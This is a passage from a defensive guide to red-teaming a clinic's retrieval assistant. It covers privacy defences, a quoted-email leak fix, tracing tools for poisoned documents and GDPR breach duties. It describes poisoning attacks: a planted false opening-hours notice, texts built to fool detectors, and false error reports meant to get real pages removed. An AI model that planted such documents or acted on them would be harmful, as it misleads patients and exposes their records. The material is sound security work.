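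The evidence for putting permissions before filters is incomplete. In their review of 72 papers, Bodea and colleagues scored proposed fixes from 0 to 1 for relevance and maturity. Access control scored 0.65 for relevance but 0.17 for maturity, and anonymisation scored 0.77 and 0.23. They found no study of how access control and anonymisation work together. The argument for this order therefore relies on how permissions and filters work, and on separate experiments in which permission checks stopped every forbidden retrieval while reworded attacks got past query screens.

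In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) encrypt users' private chunks and embeddings and attach a keyed fingerprint to each public entry so that the system can detect later changes. This helps if someone steals or edits the stored files. But the system decrypts a user's records before searching them, so encryption doesn't limit what that user can extract. A poisoned letter that arrives through the normal mailbox would presumably get a valid fingerprint too.

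### Redacting before indexing

Deleting an unused mailing list doesn't reduce answer quality. A referral letter is harder to handle because it may contain details that staff need alongside details they don't. A redaction program can delete a name or replace it with an invented name or a label such as "person".

Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, tried all three on 800 documents. They redacted either the documents before indexing or the finished replies. GPT-4o-mini summarised each document and, in a separate task, listed its private details. The same model then scored how much of the private information in the list came from the original, from 0 for none to 100 for all. Each cell gives the score for redaction before indexing, then for redaction of the reply:

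| Method | News articles | Enron emails | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete details | 8, 23 | 31, 38 | 40, 57 |
| Replace with labels | 36, 29 | 48, 43 | 59, 67 |
| Replace with invented details | 14, 11 | 30, 18 | 34, 26 |

Deleting personal details worked better than replacing them with invented ones before indexing, but replacement worked better in the reply. No method reduced leakage to zero, so a clinic can't treat redacted documents as safe for everyone. The high leakage scores for replacing details with placeholder labels may be partly a scoring error, since labelling removes the same detected details as deletion, but the judge was instructed to include placeholders when listing private information.

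Redaction before indexing seemed to do much more damage to the summaries. For the emails, deleting details beforehand gave summaries with a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.33 with the originals, compared with 0.95 for deleting them from the finished summary. ROUGE-L favors the second method, because deleting names from a summary leaves its other words in place, while a newly generated summary will use different words even if it is just as good. Similarity in meaning differed much less, with scores of 0.79 and 0.84.

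Bodea and colleagues directed each search to the correct document, so their experiment also couldn't show whether redaction makes documents harder to find. That may be the main drawback for a clinic, because a receptionist searches by patient name and may be unable to retrieve a letter once the name is deleted. The clinic could keep a staff index with names and a separate website index without any patient documents. Redacting only the replies would leave every name in the index, the prompts and possibly the logs.

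### Limiting the influence of each document

A redaction program has to recognise each private detail. Differential privacy takes another approach, limiting how much any one document can affect the replies. Let D be a corpus that contains Ms Lund's letter, and D′ the same corpus without it. A system M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible replies,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

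and the same is true with D and D′ swapped. Pr means probability, ε is the privacy budget and δ is a small extra allowance. In plain terms, adding the letter can make any reply at most e^ε times as likely, plus δ.

Suppose that without the letter, the system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of replying that Ms Lund has epilepsy. Ignoring δ, a budget of ε = 1 would let the letter raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 100,000. With ε = 10, it could rise to 22%. Many published systems use a budget of about 10. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, reviewed five of them and found no justification for that value based on real use. The methods start to give useful answers at roughly that value.

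A privacy budget can also cover much less than it appears to. If a budget of ε = 10 applies to each answer, the general bound for 100 answers is ε = 1,000. If it applies to each document, the bound for a patient with 20 documents is ε = 200. Zhang also shows that a system loses the guarantee altogether if it displays its original sources, because Ms Lund's letter can appear on the screen only if it is in the corpus.

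#### What the guarantee costs

In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model answer a question separately from each of 80 documents. The system counts the words in the 80 answers and releases the most common ones if a noisy test finds a clear gap in the counts. The model then writes the final answer using only the question and those words. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.2 (3B), the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 21.7 without retrieval, 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, retrieval generally gave no benefit.

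That budget covers a single answer. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own budget and stops using the document once that budget is used up. The system answered 100 questions within a total budget of 10 and mostly did better than a model without retrieval. On medical conversations, it lowered the score of an attack that guesses which documents are in the corpus from about 0.6 to 0.5, which is chance. But a budget of 10 would theoretically allow a score of 0.99995, so the result reflects this system and corpus more than the privacy guarantee.

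In the main tests, each document's budget covered only one use. With that limit, a receptionist who checked the same appointment twice could get the right answer only the first time. Zhang calculates that if 1% of questions match a document, there is an even chance that it will no longer be available after about 70 questions. If a quarter of questions match it, it reaches an even chance in fewer than three.

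A third option is to generate a private synthetic corpus once and answer every question from it. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) describes such a method, DP-SynRAG, with a total budget of 10. The researchers tested it on medical records with invented diseases, so the three models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training:

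| System | Correct diagnoses | Names leaked in 1,000 ordinary questions | Names leaked in 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 85–87% | 4–22 | 81–90 |
| DP-SynRAG | 61–67% | 0–2.4 | 0.25–1.25 |

DP-SynRAG's privacy gain is large, but its accuracy depended on how many records mentioned the disease. With one model, it answered 79% of questions correctly when more than 150 records mentioned the disease, and under 1% when 30 or fewer did.

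This makes differential privacy a poor fit for the clinic's staff assistant. A patient's next appointment may be in only one document, and a system that reliably gives the time reveals that the document exists. Better engineering won't remove this conflict. Differential privacy would suit a research assistant that reports which side effects patients often mention.

*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) reports a method that leaked nothing on the Enron emails, with only slightly higher perplexity than ordinary retrieval (2.89 versus 2.87; lower is better). But ordinary retrieval had leaked only 13 items, and the model was GPT-2, so this is weak evidence that the method would work as well on a current assistant.

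### Repairing the quoted emails

Suppose the clinic traces its finding to the indexing program, which labels each email with the branch of the mailbox that received it. If an email in a North mailbox quotes a South doctor, the program labels the whole email North. The clinic can't fix this by discarding quoted text, because some of the original emails are in mailboxes that the system doesn't collect.

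The team considers two fixes. One deletes names and other identifying details from emails before indexing. The other uses the patient number in each email to assign it to that patient's branch, and holds back emails without a number. Before testing either, the team decides that a fix must allow no leaks in 60 trials and reduce correct answers by no more than five in 100.

Twelve patients are too few for this comparison, so the testers plant 60 new South patients in quoted emails and ask about each one from a North login. They also ask 100 ordinary staff questions, each from a login authorized to see the answer.

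| Measure | Before | Details deleted | Branch corrected | Branch corrected, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South details in the prompt | 44 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| South details in the reply | 26 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Leaks from emails about two patients | Not tested | Not tested | 7 of 20 | 0 of 60 |
| Staff questions answered correctly | 91 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

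Deleting the details loses 32 correct answers, mostly because receptionists search by name. It also leaves five leaks where the program missed a surname. Correcting the branch loses only three answers, all from emails without a patient number. It meets both conditions and would also pass a replay of the original questions.

The clinic shouldn't close the finding yet. A tester who didn't write the fix studies how it works and looks for emails it would handle badly. The program uses the first patient number it finds, so the tester plants 20 emails that mention a North patient first and a South patient second. Seven of them leak South details to the North receptionist. The old questions couldn't have revealed this, because every email in that test was about one patient.

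In the second version, a user can retrieve an email only if they are allowed to read the records of every patient in it. The testers repeat the original test and add 60 new emails about two patients. They find no leaks, so the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is 4.9% for each kind of email. The tester who knows the fix then spends two days trying forwarded chains, mistyped numbers and patients who have changed branches, and also finds no leaks.

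The clinic adopts the second version and accepts losing four correct answers. It also removes patient emails from the website's index, since no visitor is entitled to them. The report records the two days of informed testing separately from the trial counts.

### Cleaning up a real contamination

A poisoned document in the live system needs more than a repair, because people may already have acted on its answers. Suppose a patient complains that the assistant sent them to the South branch on a Saturday. The clinic should:

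1. Save the reply, the log and a copy of the index before changing anything.
2. Block the suspected document from searches and publish the correct hours.
3. Trace every document that could have caused the answer.
4. Withdraw those documents at the source and review others from the same sender.
5. Purge their chunks, generated summaries, cached replies and any conversation memory.
6. Rebuild the index from approved files and ask the question again in new wordings.
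7. Find everyone who may have received the false answer.

The clinic needs the log for the last step. Suppose the notice was included in 31 prompts, and 12 of the replies gave the false hours, nine to staff and three to website visitors. The clinic can contact the staff but not the visitors, so it should post a correction on the website. If the live system's log stores the identifier and version of each retrieved document instead of full prompts, the team can reconstruct most of this without keeping another copy of every patient record.

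#### Tracing the responsible text

Often someone can find the answer's source by searching the saved prompt for "Saturday". Tracing tools help when the answer paraphrases its source or several poisoned documents compete. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, which starts from a user's question and a reported wrong answer. A model checks whether each retrieved text encourages that answer. The tool sets aside the suspect texts, searches again, and repeats until it has found enough harmless texts to fill the top-k.

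Across three attacks and three datasets, RAGForensics classified 97.4–99.6% of texts correctly. It did about as well when the researchers added a sentence to each poisoned text claiming that the text supported the correct answer. These tests used public questions and five planted texts per question, so they don't show how the tool would handle a single false notice at a clinic.

The search has to go beyond the top-k. If the clinic removes five poisoned notices, a sixth may take their place. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes RAGOrigin, which tests successive batches of documents in order of similarity until at least half the batches no longer produce the wrong answer. It then gives each text u a responsibility score:

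RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the text's similarity to the question, SC is how well the text helps a model predict the question, and GC is how well it helps the model predict the wrong answer. The tool puts all three on the same scale and averages them. It then splits the texts into two groups and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. It would label some texts as poisoned even if the model had made up the answer itself, so a person should read those texts before deleting anything.

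*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces a wrong answer to a few words. Its tool masks one chunk in the saved prompt and runs the model again to see whether the wrong answer disappears, then repeats this with sentences and shorter phrases. The rest of the prompt should stay fixed, because a new search might return different documents and make the wrong text look responsible. The tool scored 0.86–0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69–0.96 on MS-MARCO, where 1 is a perfect match with the planted text.

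The exact phrase can help find other copies of the same claim. Deleting only the sentence that contains it isn't enough, because the clinic no longer has grounds to trust the rest of the document. Cui and Liu also assume that users report errors honestly, but someone could complain about a correct answer to get a genuine page removed. RAGForensics would be vulnerable to this because it instructs the model to ignore whether the reported answer is true.

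Error reports may also come too late. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, which looks for the attacker's intended answer in retrieved documents before anyone reports an error. In the researchers' comparison, TRACE detected poisoning better than RAGForensics and took less time per question. A clinic could use such a tool to choose documents for review, but it should check how many genuine updates the tool flags.

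### When exposure becomes a reportable breach

A leaked planted record isn't a personal data breach, because the patient doesn't exist. But if the live system has the same fault, the clinic should immediately check its logs to see whether real patients' data has leaked. Under the GDPR, a security breach that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it, is a personal data breach, even if the data was disclosed only to staff who had no right to see it.

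Article 33 requires the clinic to notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the clinic to also tell the affected patients without undue delay. Showing a diagnosis to an unknown website visitor is likely to be high-risk. A wrongly retrieved appointment time that one receptionist saw and reported might not be, but the clinic must still record the breach and its reasons for not notifying.

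The European Data Protection Board treats an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The clinic can investigate briefly first, but it can't put off being considered aware by waiting for the red team's final report. If it doesn't yet know how many patients the breach affects, it can notify the authority and send the missing details later. If another company runs the assistant on the clinic's behalf, that company must tell the clinic about the breach without undue delay.

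If a tester sees a real name in the staging copy, the data protection officer has to decide whether the tester was authorised to see that data. A poisoned document that gives false Saturday hours involves no personal data, so it doesn't trigger the GDPR's duties on personal data breaches. A poisoned document that unlawfully changes a patient's recorded allergy could, because the GDPR's definition of a breach includes alteration of personal data.

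The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification to the authority only when the risk is high. The clinic should follow the 72-hour rule until any such change takes effect.

### Changes that require new tests

A finding can return long after the clinic has closed it. The developer who changes the chunk size may not know that an old fix depended on it. The clinic should therefore attach tests to its change process:

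| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model or its instructions | Several extraction attacks, planted instructions and ordinary questions |
| Parser or text cleaner | Marker files in every format, including long PDFs and scans |
| Chunk size, embedding model, reranker or k | Both tests on a fully rebuilt index, with planted text in several positions |
| New data source | Search for personal data, check who can write to it, and plant a document through it |
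| Roles or permissions | Forbidden and permitted questions from every role, including through the cache |
| New tool or output format | Forced replies, raw-data requests and everything the server sends |

Whenever a filter or other fix changes, the team should rerun the test for the finding it closed. If a vendor can replace the model without notice, the clinic should ask for a fixed version or run a small set of test questions every day. If the replies to those questions change, the team should start the full retest.

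Small changes don't need the full red-teaming programme. If the manager adds one page of opening hours to an approved source, the normal ingestion checks should be enough. But connecting the public health wiki gives strangers a new way to write to the corpus, so the team should test that route before any of its pages enter the live index.
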